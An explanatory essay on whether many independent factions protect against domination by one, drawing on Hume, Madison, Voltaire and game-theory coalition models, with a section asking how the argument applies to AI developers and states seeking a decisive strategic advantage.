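# Many factions as protection against domination by one, and the application to AI

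## What the argument claims and what it assumes

An old argument in political thought is that when there are many independent factions, none is likely to dominate, because the others will combine against any that comes close. A faction here is anything that has its own interests and can act on its own, such as a party, an army, a state or a company that develops AI. When the factions are states, the argument is usually called the balance of power. James Madison used a version of it in the 1780s to defend a large republic. Writers on AI now ask whether it would hold among AI developers, states that use AI, and AI systems themselves.

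The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), saw the idea in practice in ancient Greece, where "every prevailing power was sure to meet with a confederacy against it", often made up of its former friends. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won a great victory at Leuctra, then switched to Sparta's side. The Athenians claimed to be acting out of generosity, but Hume attributed the switch to jealousy of the conquerors, and his argument doesn't require a nobler motive.

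### The argument in steps

1. Several factions exist, and each holds only a minority of all power.
2. One of them grows.
3. The others see that its dominance would cost them something they value, such as territory, income or the freedom to decide for themselves.
4. They combine, and together they outweigh it.
5. The growing faction foresees this and holds back.

If the fifth step works well, the coalition in the fourth seldom has to form, which makes the argument hard to test. A faction that held back for fear of a coalition leaves much the same historical record as one that never wanted to dominate, so most of the visible evidence comes from cases where a faction tried to dominate anyway.

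The argument's conclusion is about domination, which is a separate matter from peace. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, combined the two by defining a stable system as one in which no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive and large-scale war does not occur. They called the link between the number of actors and stability one of the most widely accepted ideas in the balance-of-power tradition, and inferred from it that wars should become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two leading powers to several. But many factions could fight one another constantly without any of them winning control, and a dominant empire could keep the peace for a long time.

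### How factions can be both independent and allied

The argument requires factions to be independent of one another yet able to ally. Both are possible because two factions can disagree on almost everything and still not want a third to dictate to them. Hume's example is Hiero, king of Syracuse in the third century BC. Hiero was an ally of Rome, but he sent help to Rome's main rival, Carthage, when a war threatened to destroy Carthage. Hume quotes the Greek historian Polybius, who explained that Hiero could keep his lands in Sicily and his friendship with Rome only if Carthage survived. Without Carthage, nobody could have opposed whatever Rome chose to do.

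*Grand strategy*, an explainer by McCallion (2024) for the think tank Defense Priorities, gives later examples of the same thing: Catholics allied with Protestants, monarchies with republics, and capitalists with communists, each time against a common threat. McCallion notes in a companion piece that such alliances are usually temporary and aimed at a specific danger. The members keep their own armies and aims, and can leave.

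If two of five equal factions merge permanently, four remain, and the merged one starts with two fifths of all power. Factions that are separate in name can also share an owner, a supplier or a weak point. For example, three armies that get their ammunition from one depot offer little protection against whoever controls it.

### Power, balancing and the alternatives to balancing

Power is the means to get one's way against resistance. It has no single unit of measurement. Analysts look at economies, populations and armed forces, but McCallion warns that these indicators are imperfect and often impossible to compare. During the Cold War, for example, the Soviet Union could deploy more troops in Europe, while the United States had better technology. Power also weakens with distance, and a faction with more at stake will commit more of its resources. For these reasons Afghanistan, one of the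 world's poorest countries, outlasted British, Soviet and American forces.

Decisive power is the ability to impose one's will on all the others combined and to keep doing so. Rome had it around the Mediterranean after subduing its neighbours. In 1833 the German historian Leopold von Ranke proposed a test for a great power, which was the ability to hold out against all the others united. Decisive power is a stricter test, because a state that is impossible to conquer may still be unable to conquer anyone else.

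Balancing means resisting the strongest faction. A state can balance internally, by building up its own strength, as the United States did when it used nuclear weapons to offset Soviet numbers. It can also balance externally, through alliances, as Britain did in the coalitions against Napoleon. A blocking coalition is a group of weaker factions that together can stop the strongest.

Bandwagoning means joining the strongest faction instead. Mussolini did this when he declared war on France in 1940, hoping to gain territory. Buck-passing means leaving others to resist. The Nazi–Soviet pact of 1939 may be an example, since it left France and Britain to face Germany. But Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, points out that one could equally call it bandwagoning to divert an attack. The labels partly describe motives, which outsiders cannot always tell apart.

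Polarity is the number of leading powers in a system. A unipolar system has one dominant power. A bipolar system has two leading powers, as during the Cold War, and a multipolar system has several comparable ones, as Europe did for most of the century after 1815. A state that dominates all the others in its system is a hegemon.

Walt (1987) argues in *The Origins of Alliances* that the chances of any durable empire depend largely on whether its potential victims work together or the would-be hegemon can keep them isolated and weak. He concludes that states balance against a threatening power far more often than they bandwagon, or side with it. Schweller objects that Walt looks only at states facing a significant external threat, and so leaves out states that pick a side for gain. Stalin's entry into the war against Japan in 1945, for example, had more to do with spoils than with safety. The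 objection challenges the third step of the argument, because a faction that expects a share of the winnings does not see the leader's rise as harmful to itself, and so will not join the coalition to block it.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that *n* factions each start with a strength of 1, and that one grows while the others stay the same. The others have a combined strength of *n* − 1, so the growing faction outweighs them only when its own strength exceeds *n* − 1. At that threshold it holds exactly half of all power, whatever the value of *n*. To pass it, the faction must grow to more than twice its starting strength if there are three factions, more than four times if there are five, and more than nine times if there are ten.

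Factions may start with unequal power, so having many of them helps only to the extent that it keeps the largest one small. To outweigh the rest combined, a faction that begins with a share *s* of all power must grow by a factor of more than (1 − *s*)/*s*. For one of ten equal factions, *s* is 0.1 and the factor is 9. If one of the ten already holds 45 per cent, the factor is only about 1.2, which is less than the factor of 2 for three equal factions.

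A faction needs less growth to outmatch all the others combined if it grows at their expense, because absorbing a neighbour both adds to its own side and subtracts from the opposing side. If one of ten equal factions absorbs five others, it outweighs the remaining four by six to four after growing to six times its original strength. It would have to grow to nine times its strength just to match the other nine if they stayed intact. A faction that chooses to join the stronger side shifts the totals in the same way without a fight.

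All of this assumes that the others use their full strength. If they use only a fraction *f* of it, the threshold falls to *f*(*n* − 1).

| Equal factions at the start | All of the others' strength | Three quarters | Two thirds | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 6.75 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Leader's share of all power at the threshold | 50% | 43% | 40% | 33% |

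The first three rows give the multiple of its starting strength that the leader must exceed. With three factions and half the others' strength, the multiple is 1, so any growth puts the leader above the threshold.

The fractions in the table roughly match what historians of alliances have found. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, estimated that states fulfil their alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found 50 per cent. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* puts the figure at about two thirds over two hundred years, with lower reliability after 1945. These figures count promises kept, so they are only a loose guide to *f*. An ally can honour a treaty by sending a token force. But aggressors are more likely to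 attack where they doubt an alliance, so the alliances tested in war may be less reliable than average.

The sums also assume that the more powerful side wins, which is often wrong. Distance, terrain and nuclear weapons help defenders, so a leader with slightly more than half of all power might not be able to conquer anyone. The sums leave out time as well. The others may also grow, but if the leader's strength compounds, the leader may pass the threshold before they have agreed on anything.

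### The conditions

The argument therefore rests on six conditions:

1. No faction is already near half of all power.
2. The others notice a bid for dominance.
3. They act in time.
4. They share the cost.
5. They are independent of one another, and of the leader.
6. The coalition does not become the new dominant power.

Hume himself described a case that is awkward for the argument. Rome never met the general confederacy that its conquests should have provoked, and it subdued its neighbours one after another. By the time Hannibal invaded Italy, Rome and Carthage were fighting for universal empire. This was not hard to see, and at least one Greek, Agelaus of Naupactus, saw it. Yet Philip of Macedon stayed neutral until Hannibal was winning, and then signed a treaty to help Carthage conquer Italy. Rhodes and the Achaean League, both famous for prudent policy, later helped Rome against Philip.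 Massinissa, a North African king, helped Rome against Carthage, when in Hume's view a simple agreement between the two would have kept the Romans out of Africa. Hume had the benefit of hindsight, but his account suggests that these powers failed to unite because they cared more about quarrels closer to home, more than because they lacked information.

Acting in time matters because the chance to form a coalition may not last. Some scholars McCallion discusses accept that states balance under ordinary competition, but hold that once a hegemon is established, weaker states can only side with it ("bandwagon"), which makes it stronger still. On that view, a coalition that would have succeeded early may be impossible later, even if every potential member now wants it.

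Factions may contribute too little to stopping the leader, because each benefits whether or not it helped. McCallion's example is NATO, where the United States has an economy roughly the size of the other members' combined but spends twice as much on defence as all of them together. Rivals may contribute more than friends would. In a model by Niou and Zeigler, enemies who ally against a common threat commit more resources and free-ride less because they distrust each other, and the weaker allies commit a larger proportion of what they have. This is a result in a model, but it gives some reason to think that a coalition of suspicious rivals is more workable than it sounds.

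The sixth condition, which is easy to overlook, concerns what a coalition does after it defeats the strongest faction. The coalition will often hold most of the remaining power. If it stays together, it can dominate everyone else, as it stopped the strongest faction from doing. If some of its members can expel the rest, the contest starts again with fewer factions. Researchers use formal models of coalitions to try to establish when this happens. The Athenians, as Hume describes them, avoided it by changing sides as soon as their partner won, but this protects the system only while someone is still free to switch.

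### Why people ask the question about AI

Frontier developers are the few organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the best current level. The worry is that one of them, or a state that controls one, could turn a technological lead into decisive power. In AI debates this is called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which is a level of advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the winner might have to be safe from future attacks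 as well as present ones.

Writers disagree about how large a lead would be enough. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, on how rapid progress could give a nation with even a small initial lead a decisive advantage. None of the security experts interviewed for the paper was confident of predicting the outcome. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma, studies a scenario in which a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) becomes lasting economic dominance.

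The cost of AI could also limit the number of factions. Better AI has so far required more computing power, data and electricity. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, warns that the few parties able to pay for the largest systems might capture all the economic value those systems generate. Its author fears that concentrated power could be the "default path".

Anthropic takes a similar view in the document it published in January 2026 to guide the behaviour of its Claude models. The company would be "reasonably optimistic" about a world with very advanced technology and a balance of power roughly like today's, and prefers that to a more centralised path, even one based on values that sound appealing now. The document also describes a check within a faction. People who seized power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate,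 and enough refusals could stop them. If AI systems can do that work, a leader would no longer need those people to cooperate.

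## Mathematical models of coalitions against the strongest

One reason more factions might protect against domination by one is that they can form more coalitions. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) describes the argument that the more states there are, and the more evenly they share power, the more coalitions could form to block a bid for hegemony.

The number of coalitions that can outweigh the strongest faction grows quickly with the number of factions. Suppose every faction starts with a strength of 1, and one of them doubles to 2. With three factions, no coalition outweighs the leader, because the other two together only equal it. With five factions, five coalitions of the others outweigh it, and with ten factions, 466 do.

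Many of those coalitions would never form, because a faction that joins one has to consider what its partners will do after they win. Three models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, deal with this problem. In all three, a side with more than half of all power can overcome the rest. The models differ mainly in what factions can offer one another, which determines who survives.

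### Niou and Ordeshook: surviving by being needed

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) models states as players that each have some amount of a single resource, which they both want and fight with. The total is fixed, so one state can gain only if another loses. A coalition is winning if it holds more than half of the total.

Play begins when a winning coalition threatens the other states by proposing a new division of resources that would leave its members better off. The threatened states can make a counterproposal, which may win over some of the attackers, or they can give resources away. Every state wants more resources but cares first about surviving. Before joining an attack or an alliance, it works out which contests would follow and how it would do in them. Niou and Ordeshook call this foresight their critical assumption.

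A system of states can be stable in two senses. Under system stability, no state's existence is at risk. Under resource stability, no state's resources are at risk either. A system can have system stability without resource stability, in which case states may gain and lose resources but none disappears. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle 1998) describes a resource-stable system as frozen, because the distribution of power cannot change.

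A state's survival depends on whether it is essential, meaning that at least one winning coalition would lose its majority without it. An essential state can answer a threat because it always has something to offer a potential ally, while a state that is not essential has nothing to offer, and the others can divide up its resources. The system is therefore stable when every state is essential.

Suppose state A has 120 units, B has 100 and C has 80. A majority of the 300 units is anything over 150. Any two states have a majority together and none has one alone, so all three are essential.

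Suppose that A and B threaten to destroy C. They would then have 300 units to divide. If either took more than 150, it could destroy the other afterwards, so the only division that both can safely accept is 150 each. C can prevent the attack by giving A 30 units, which leaves A with 150, B with 100 and C with 50. A then has as much as it would have had after the war, and C has lost 30 units instead of 80. C gives the units to A because A is closest to half the total, whereas raising B to 150 would take 50 units.

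No state can profitably move from the new division (150, 100, 50), so it is resource-stable and C is safe, even though C has strengthened a state that was about to attack it. A has exactly half the resources, so it cannot defeat B and C together, and they cannot defeat it. A could still beat C with B's help, but A would fight only if it gained something, and any gain would take it past 150 and let it defeat B. B would therefore refuse to help, and C would refuse to join A against B for the same reason.

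The state that gives up resources need not be the weakest. If B and C had threatened A, A could have escaped the threat by giving B 50 units, the smallest transfer that would have worked. This would have left A with 70, B with 150 and C with 80, so A would have survived but gone from the strongest state to the weakest.

The result can change with a fourth state. Suppose the four states have 110, 100, 85 and 5 units. Any two of the larger three have a majority, since the weakest pair has 185 units, but none of them has a majority alone, even with the fourth state's 5 units. The smallest state therefore never makes the difference between winning and losing. It also can't protect itself by transferring its units, because even the strongest state would need 40 more to reach 150, half the total. The others can take its 5 units without weakening any coalition they might later need.

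Small size alone doesn't put a state in danger. If the four states have 146, 100, 48 and 6 units, the one with 6 is essential, because it can give a majority either to the leader, for a total of 152, or to the two middle states, for a total of 154. It also has enough to give the leader the 4 units that would raise it to exactly 150. A minor faction may be safer beside one very strong faction than among three roughly equal ones, provided that the strong one stays at or below half of the total.

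In this model, an added faction is therefore safe only if it is essential. Adding it may also change whether the existing factions are essential, since a state can be essential in one distribution of power and superfluous in another.

In the 1986 model, states can make and trust fairly elaborate bargains. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, rebuilt the theory as a game with no outside enforcement of agreements, and found that a balance of power could still ensure the survival of every state. They conclude only that this works in at least one abstract world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. The result refutes the claim that states without a common authority must end up dominated by one of them, but it doesn't establish how often real states avoid this.

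### Wagner: why three may be the most stable number

*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) models the fighting in more detail. The players are again states with resources. They take turns choosing where to direct their resources, and each knows all previous choices. A state that attacks without meeting resistance absorbs its victim's resources at a certain rate, and switching forces from one opponent to another takes time.

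Suppose again that A (120 units) and B (100 units) attack C (80 units). C directs its forces at B, so A meets no resistance and absorbs C's resources faster than B can. If this continues, A will pass 150 units and be able to destroy B as well, so B has to stop attacking C and turn against A first. C survives but may lose a good deal, depending on how quickly A absorbs its resources and how long B takes to redirect its forces.

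The victim survives because its attackers cannot trust each other over the spoils. Wagner suggests that the division of Germany after 1945 may be a real case. The United States and the Soviet Union had defeated Germany together, then came into conflict over what to do with it. He finds that conflict of interest promotes stability.

Powell and Niou each pointed out to Wagner that C could do better by paying A enough to bring it to exactly half, as in Niou and Ordeshook's model. Wagner replied that this works only if B has no chance to respond before the payment is complete, because otherwise B and C would both prefer to join forces against A if A tried to exploit the offer. The two models differ on how C saves itself because their assumptions about timing differ. A quick or secret payment favours A by denying B the chance to make a counter-offer.

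Wagner shows that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable when total resources are fixed. He also finds that three is the most stable number under a particular definition of stability. This counts against the idea that each additional faction makes the system safer.

A system of three states is special because every state is essential as long as none has more than half the total. Any two states then outweigh the third, so all three are safe. With two states and a fixed total, any inequality gives one of them a majority, so only an exactly equal division is safe. With four or more, a state can be inessential even when no state is dominant, as was the case for the state with 5 units.

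Suppose every possible division of resources among the states is equally likely. The chances, to the nearest per cent, are then as follows.

| Number of states | One has more than half | None has more than half, but at least one is not essential | None has more than half and all are essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 31% | 36% | 32% |

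The percentages are only an illustration, since power is never handed out by lot, but they show two effects that are easy to confuse. Each added state makes it less likely that one state starts out dominant, which supports the old argument. But once there are more than three states, the absence of a dominant one no longer guarantees that all will survive. Someone worried only about domination should therefore prefer more states, as the first column of percentages shows, while the last column, which is relevant to a small state worried about its own survival, hardly improves.

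The losses of small states may affect whether one state can dominate later. If stronger states absorb the superfluous ones, the number of factions falls, and the survivors grow without defeating a serious opponent. Deutsch and Singer cite a similar decline among Italian city states, from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 by 1527.

Deutsch and Singer nevertheless expected wars to be fewer and milder when there are more leading powers, partly because more powers have more relationships with each other. There is 1 relationship between two states, but there are 3 among three states, 10 among five and 45 among ten. With more relationships, two states that quarrel over one matter are more likely to need each other for another. Each state also has to spread its attention over more rivals, so it has less left for any single quarrel, and an arms race between two of them should escalate more slowly.

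Motin argues that systems of three great powers have been more warlike than systems with either two or many. This is largely compatible with Wagner's result about three states, which concerns whether all of them survive, not how often they fight.

Deutsch and Singer count divided attention as a gain because they are concerned with escalation, and states that pay less attention to each of their many rivals may quarrel less with the strongest one. But such states may also be slower to notice that the strongest is making a bid for dominance, which could be a problem for the old argument because the coalition has to form in time.

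Wagner's findings about equality and agreements also challenge common assumptions. The most stable peaceful distributions in his model are unequal. The frozen position (150, 100, 50) helps explain why, since the leader's size makes the others refuse to help it. He also finds that states can become less secure if they gain the ability to make binding agreements. If A and B could bind themselves to split C's resources and never attack each other afterwards, nothing would protect C.

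### Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin: coalitions that can turn on their own members

Both earlier models are about whether victims survive an attack. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, focus on what a coalition does after it has won. They had in mind dictatorships, juntas and ruling parties, where no court or constitution can hold members to their promises.

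Each player has a fixed amount of power, which the paper likens to guns. At the start, everyone belongs to the ruling group. A randomly chosen member proposes a smaller group that includes him or her. The members of the proposed group vote on it in turn, and everyone left out counts as voting against. If those in favour hold more than half of the current group's power, they permanently eliminate the outsiders, and the process starts again inside the smaller group. If every member has had a turn to propose and no elimination has passed, the game ends and the remaining members share society's resources.

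Players want to be in the final group. Among the groups that include them, they prefer the one with the least total power, because their own share of the group's power is then largest. No player can commit to giving a partner a bigger share than the partner's power would give it, or to not eliminating the partner later.

The paper needs two definitions:

- A coalition is *winning* within a group if it has more than half of that group's power. A variant of the model requires a larger majority.
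- A coalition is *self-enforcing* if it contains no smaller coalition that is both winning within it and self-enforcing itself.

The definition of a self-enforcing coalition refers to itself, but one can apply it by starting with the smallest coalitions and working up. A single player is self-enforcing because there is no one else to remove. Two players of unequal power are not, because the stronger can remove the weaker. Three players are self-enforcing as long as the strongest has less power than the other two combined. Any two of them could remove the third, but the weaker of those two refuses because the stronger could then remove it.

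Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the final outcome is the weakest coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing, or the whole group if no smaller coalition qualifies. If no two coalitions have equal power, this outcome is unique and does not depend on the order in which players propose and vote.

#### Removing the strongest, or the weakest

Suppose four factions have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win. The three weaker factions have 12 together, and none of them outweighs the other two, so their coalition is winning and self-enforcing. Any trio that includes the strongest faction would not last, because 10 is more than any two of the others combined. The weaker factions know this, so they decline the strongest faction's offers and join forces to remove it.

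This is the outcome the old argument predicts, and it depends little on the leader's strength. If the other three factions have powers of 3, 4 and 5, they remove a fourth with any power between 5 and 12. Above 12, the fourth is stronger than the other three combined and rules alone. Growing from 6 to 11 therefore doesn't make the leader any safer. It is safe only if it can grow past 12 before the others act.

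With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the result is the opposite, and the strongest faction survives. The three weakest have a majority together, with 13 of the total 23, but 7 is more than 2 and 4 combined, so the faction with 7 would eliminate both its partners once the strongest had gone. The factions with 2 and 4 therefore won't join it. The only stable trio is 4, 7 and 10, in which the strongest has slightly less power than the other two combined. That trio eliminates the weakest faction.

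Three weak factions could trust one another enough to act in the first case, because they were close in strength, but not in the second. Whether the leader's rivals can act together depends on how power is distributed among them, as well as how much they have in total.

A faction can lose its place in the final coalition by growing stronger. In another of the paper's examples, five players have power of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21, and the final coalition consists of the players with 2, 20 and 21. If the strongest player's power rises from 21 to 40, the players with 10, 15 and 20 combine and remove that player. Acemoglu and colleagues note that players might therefore want to give up some of their power before the game begins.

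#### One death in a group of five

If a faction with 20 joins the first example, the powers are 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The strongest faction now has just under half of the total of 42. The other four have 22 between them, enough to remove it, but the factions with 3, 4 and 5 would then remove the one with 10. The faction with 10 foresees this and refuses to take part. Every other possible coalition either lacks a majority or would go on to remove some of its own members, so all five factions remain.

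The second-strongest faction thus protects the strongest only because it fears its weaker partners. If any one of the four smaller factions disappears, the leader outweighs the rest combined and rules alone. If the leader disappears, the factions with 3, 4 and 5 remove the one with 10.

Acemoglu and colleagues use this example to interpret the Politburo, the highest ruling body of the Soviet Union. Of the 40 people who joined it between 1919 and 1952, only 12 survived through 1952. Of the 28 deaths, 17 were executions that the Politburo itself had decided on. The paper points to three episodes in which a death was followed by an upheaval:

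- After two members, Tomsky and Ordzhonikidze, killed themselves, the regime executed 11 current or former members in less than a year. Several of the men it executed in 1939 had themselves voted for the execution of colleagues two years earlier.
- Zhdanov died of a heart attack in 1948, after nine years in which no member had been executed. His rivals Beria and Malenkov then had his associates in the government executed.
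- When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria became the most powerful politician in the country. Four months later his colleagues overthrew him, and he was later executed. In the example he is the faction with 10, which loses its protection when the faction with 20 dies.

The fit is suggestive, but nobody measured these men's power. The paper uses numbers chosen to illustrate the story, and different numbers would give a different prediction. It also acknowledges that a contest between two established groups could explain the events of 1948 just as well.

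#### Why three, seven and fifteen

The model gives a result about numbers when the players are nearly equal, meaning that no two are exactly alike but a coalition with more members always has more power than one with fewer.

A group of one is self-enforcing, but a group of two is not. A group of three is self-enforcing because the only majorities inside it are pairs, and pairs break up. Groups of four and five are not, because three members form a majority that holds together. A group of six also fails, because three members can have slightly more power than the other three. A group of seven holds together because three members fall short of a majority, and any majority of four, five or six would itself break up. The next self-enforcing size is fifteen, in which seven members fall just short of half. Each size is twice the last plus one, so the sizes are 2*ᵏ* − 1 for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so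 on.

Five nearly equal factions therefore shrink to three. Because players prefer the weakest coalition that works, the three weakest remove the two strongest. With powers of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the three weakest have 297 out of 500. The coalition forms even though no faction has tried to dominate, because its members can take what the others have and trust one another enough to stop there.

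This outcome offers some protection against a single dominant faction, because the eliminations end at three. A sole ruler emerges only if an outside shock, such as a death or a collapse, removes one of the three. Larger groups can absorb more shocks. If one of seven disappears, the remaining six shrink to three, and only a second loss leads to a sole ruler.

| Nearly equal factions at the start | Factions that remain | Further losses before one rules alone |
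|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 15 | 15 | 3 |

On this account, having more factions does give protection, but the number must roughly double to withstand one more loss. Going from three factions to five or six adds no protection once the eliminations are over. The remaining coalition also has complete control over everyone it has removed, so for them a group of three may be no better than a single master.

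Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under simple majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition of factions stops being self-enforcing if it gains or loses one member. If the newcomer is weak enough, the existing members remove it. If it is of similar strength, it may replace one of them. Merging two self-enforcing coalitions doesn't produce a self-enforcing one either. If two self-enforcing trios merge, the stronger trio holds most of the power in the new group of six, so the six cannot all stay together. The coalition that ends up in control may include members of both trios.

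#### How trust between a few can endanger the rest

In the model, requiring a larger majority to eliminate a faction can allow eliminations that a simple majority would prevent. Three factions with power 3, 4 and 5 are stable under a simple majority. If an elimination instead requires 58 per cent of the group's power, the faction with 4 can no longer eliminate the faction with 3 once the two are alone, because it has only 57.1 per cent of their combined power. The two can therefore trust each other, and together they have 58.3 per cent of the original group's power, so they eliminate the faction with 5.

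Binding agreements work in the same way. If the factions with 3 and 4 could sign a treaty that neither could break, they would have no reason to keep the third, so an alliance that makes its members safer may make everyone outside it less safe. Khovanskaya, Egorov and Sonin, in *A Model of Balance of Power When N>2*, apply the theory to states and find that even a temporary binding agreement can make a minimal coalition possible and destroy the stability of a large one. Wagner reached a similar conclusion with a different model.

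#### Why the models disagree about who survives

Niou and Ordeshook's test gives a different answer for the same numbers. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, all four factions should survive because each is essential to some majority. The strongest needs only one partner, and the other three can outweigh it only together. Every faction should also survive with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, or when there are five nearly equal factions. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, at least one faction is eliminated in each of these cases.

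The models disagree because they allow a threatened faction different options. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, it can change the balance of power before the attack by handing over resources. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, it cannot transfer power, and promising to take a smaller share later does not protect it. A faction with 10 units of power can't save itself by giving some of its guns to the others, even though it would be willing to.

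Which model fits better depends on the kind of power at issue. States can cede territory, and companies can sell shares or license technology, but a politician's reputation or a general's hold over his troops is much harder to give away. If factions can transfer power quickly and visibly, there is more reason to expect both weak and strong factions to survive. Otherwise, a coalition that has removed one rival may well go on to remove another.

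### War costs, secrecy and growth

All three models assume that fighting destroys little or nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues include only a tiny loss for each round of elimination, and in the examples with 300 units nothing is lost when resources change hands. Real wars destroy much of what the winner hoped to gain, which ought to make factions more willing to settle.

Powell's own model has only two states, which take turns proposing how to divide a territory. Either can attack instead of answering a proposal. Each state compares what it already has with what it could expect from a war, after subtracting the losses from fighting. Suppose a state has half of the territory and a 70 per cent chance of winning all of it, and that its losses from fighting would be equivalent to 10 per cent of the territory. War is then worth 60 per cent of the territory to it, so it will demand more than its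 current half. If it already had 65 per cent, it would leave things as they are.

In Powell's model, the danger of war comes from a mismatch between a state's power and its current share of the territory. An even balance of power is safe if the territory is also evenly divided, and a lopsided one can be just as safe if the stronger state already has the larger share. Powell also finds that two states that know everything about each other always reach a deal, and that war is possible only when each is unsure how willing the other is to fight.

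That reassuring result about openness doesn't hold for three states. When two states bargain with full information and no risk of broken promises, there is always some agreement that both prefer to war. *More Dangerous Than Dyads* (Gallop, 2016) finds that with three states, war can be an equilibrium even under these conditions, meaning that no state would do better by changing its own plan. It also finds that the number of actors and the way they ally both affect the risk of war. Adding a third faction may therefore help to prevent domination while making war more likely.

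Wagner's game also leaves out secrecy, since each state sees every earlier move. If a state didn't know that its ally had accepted a payment from the victim, it couldn't turn on the ally in time. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, players know one another's exact strength, and outcomes often depend on small differences. In the group with 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, the leader would rule alone if it had 23 instead of 20, so a faction that underestimated the leader's strength by 3 could think its position was stable when it was hopeless.

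In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, elimination is also permanent, and the game is played once, without repeated shocks. They name these as the two main assumptions for later work to change. In practice, defeated states and parties often return, and the prospect of their return gives a coalition a reason to treat them less harshly.

Growth is the most serious omission for the old argument. In a 1989 book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose extended the theory to growing economies, preventive wars, the costs of fighting and geography. They redefined resource stability to allow changes in the distribution of power that result only from some economies doing better than others.

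In the example with 300 units, C's payment of 30 units to A protects C when the total is fixed, but gives A decisive power when only A is growing. Suppose that A, with 120 units, grows by 10 per cent a year while B and C stay at 100 and 80. Without the payment, B and C together outweigh A for four years, which gives them some time to act, and A overtakes them in the fifth. If C has already made the payment, A starts level with the other two combined and outweighs them as soon as it grows at all.

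## Madison's case for many factions in a large republic

In the three game-theory models, factions can find one another, bargain and act together. By contrast, James Madison argued that rights would be safer in a large republic because its many groups would find it hard to combine.

In *The Federalist 10*, Madison disputed the view of most theorists of his time that a republic had to be small. A New York newspaper published the essay in November 1787, while the American states were deciding whether to adopt the new Constitution. Madison worried mainly about a majority using its votes to oppress everyone else.

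### Why a larger republic should be safer

Madison defines a faction as any group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other citizens' rights or with the lasting interests of the community. Such a group needs no leader or organisation, so debtors who would all vote to cancel their debts are a faction even if they have never met.

Madison considers two ways to remove the causes of faction and rejects both. A government could abolish liberty, but he thinks that would be worse than faction itself. It could also try to give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests, but people who reason imperfectly and are free to do so will always disagree. They also differ in their ability to acquire property, so they own different amounts and kinds of it, which he calls the most common and durable source of factions. When a legislature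 votes on private debts, creditors and debtors are judges in their own case, and the larger side will probably win. Wise statesmen might settle such conflicts fairly, but they "will not always be at the helm".

That leaves controlling the effects of faction. If a faction is a minority, the majority can vote it down. If it is a majority, something must either keep its members from sharing a motive to oppress others or prevent them from acting on it. Madison had little faith that conscience would restrain them. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson a month earlier, he wrote that a person's rights would not be safe in the hands of two others who had a grudge against him, and asked whether two hundred thousand people would treat one hundred thousand any better.

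A larger republic takes in more kinds of interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive to oppress. If a majority does share one, its members will have more trouble discovering their strength and acting together. Distrust among people with dishonest aims also hinders them more when more of them have to agree. A rage for paper money or for abolishing debts would therefore be less likely to take over the whole Union than a single state.

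A simple calculation illustrates the first effect. Suppose a country consists of equal groups, each with the same independent chance of wanting to oppress some minority. The table gives the chance that more than half of the groups want to.

| Number of groups | Each is 30% likely to want it | Each is 60% likely to want it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 9 | 10% | 73% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% |

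Having more groups makes an oppressive majority less likely if the motive to oppress is uncommon, but more likely if it is common. Variety therefore protects people better from unusual passions than from widespread prejudice. It did little for enslaved Americans, because most of the free population's many interests accepted or tolerated slavery. The groups must also form their opinions separately. Fifteen groups offer no more protection than one if a single newspaper, party or economic crisis leads them all to the same idea at once.

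Voltaire had made a similar point about religion half a century earlier. In *Letters on the English* (1733), he wrote that if England had only one religion, the government might become arbitrary, and if it had two, "the people would cut one another's throats", but with so many, people lived happily and in peace. He observed that Jews, Muslims and Christians traded with one another at London's Royal Exchange and called only bankrupts infidels.

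His example is weaker than it sounds, because the sects were far from equal. According to the Voltaire Foundation's *Religion in eighteenth-century England*, the Church of England was the dominant sect and the official church, with the monarch at its head. The variety of sects may have helped keep the peace, but it hadn't stopped one church from gaining a privileged position.

### How this differs from balancing

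Madison's argument relies on groups failing to combine, which conflicts with balancing, where groups must combine to resist a tyrant. Distance, distrust and differing interests hinder any large coalition, so conditions that prevent an oppressive majority from forming may also prevent people from uniting against a tyrant.

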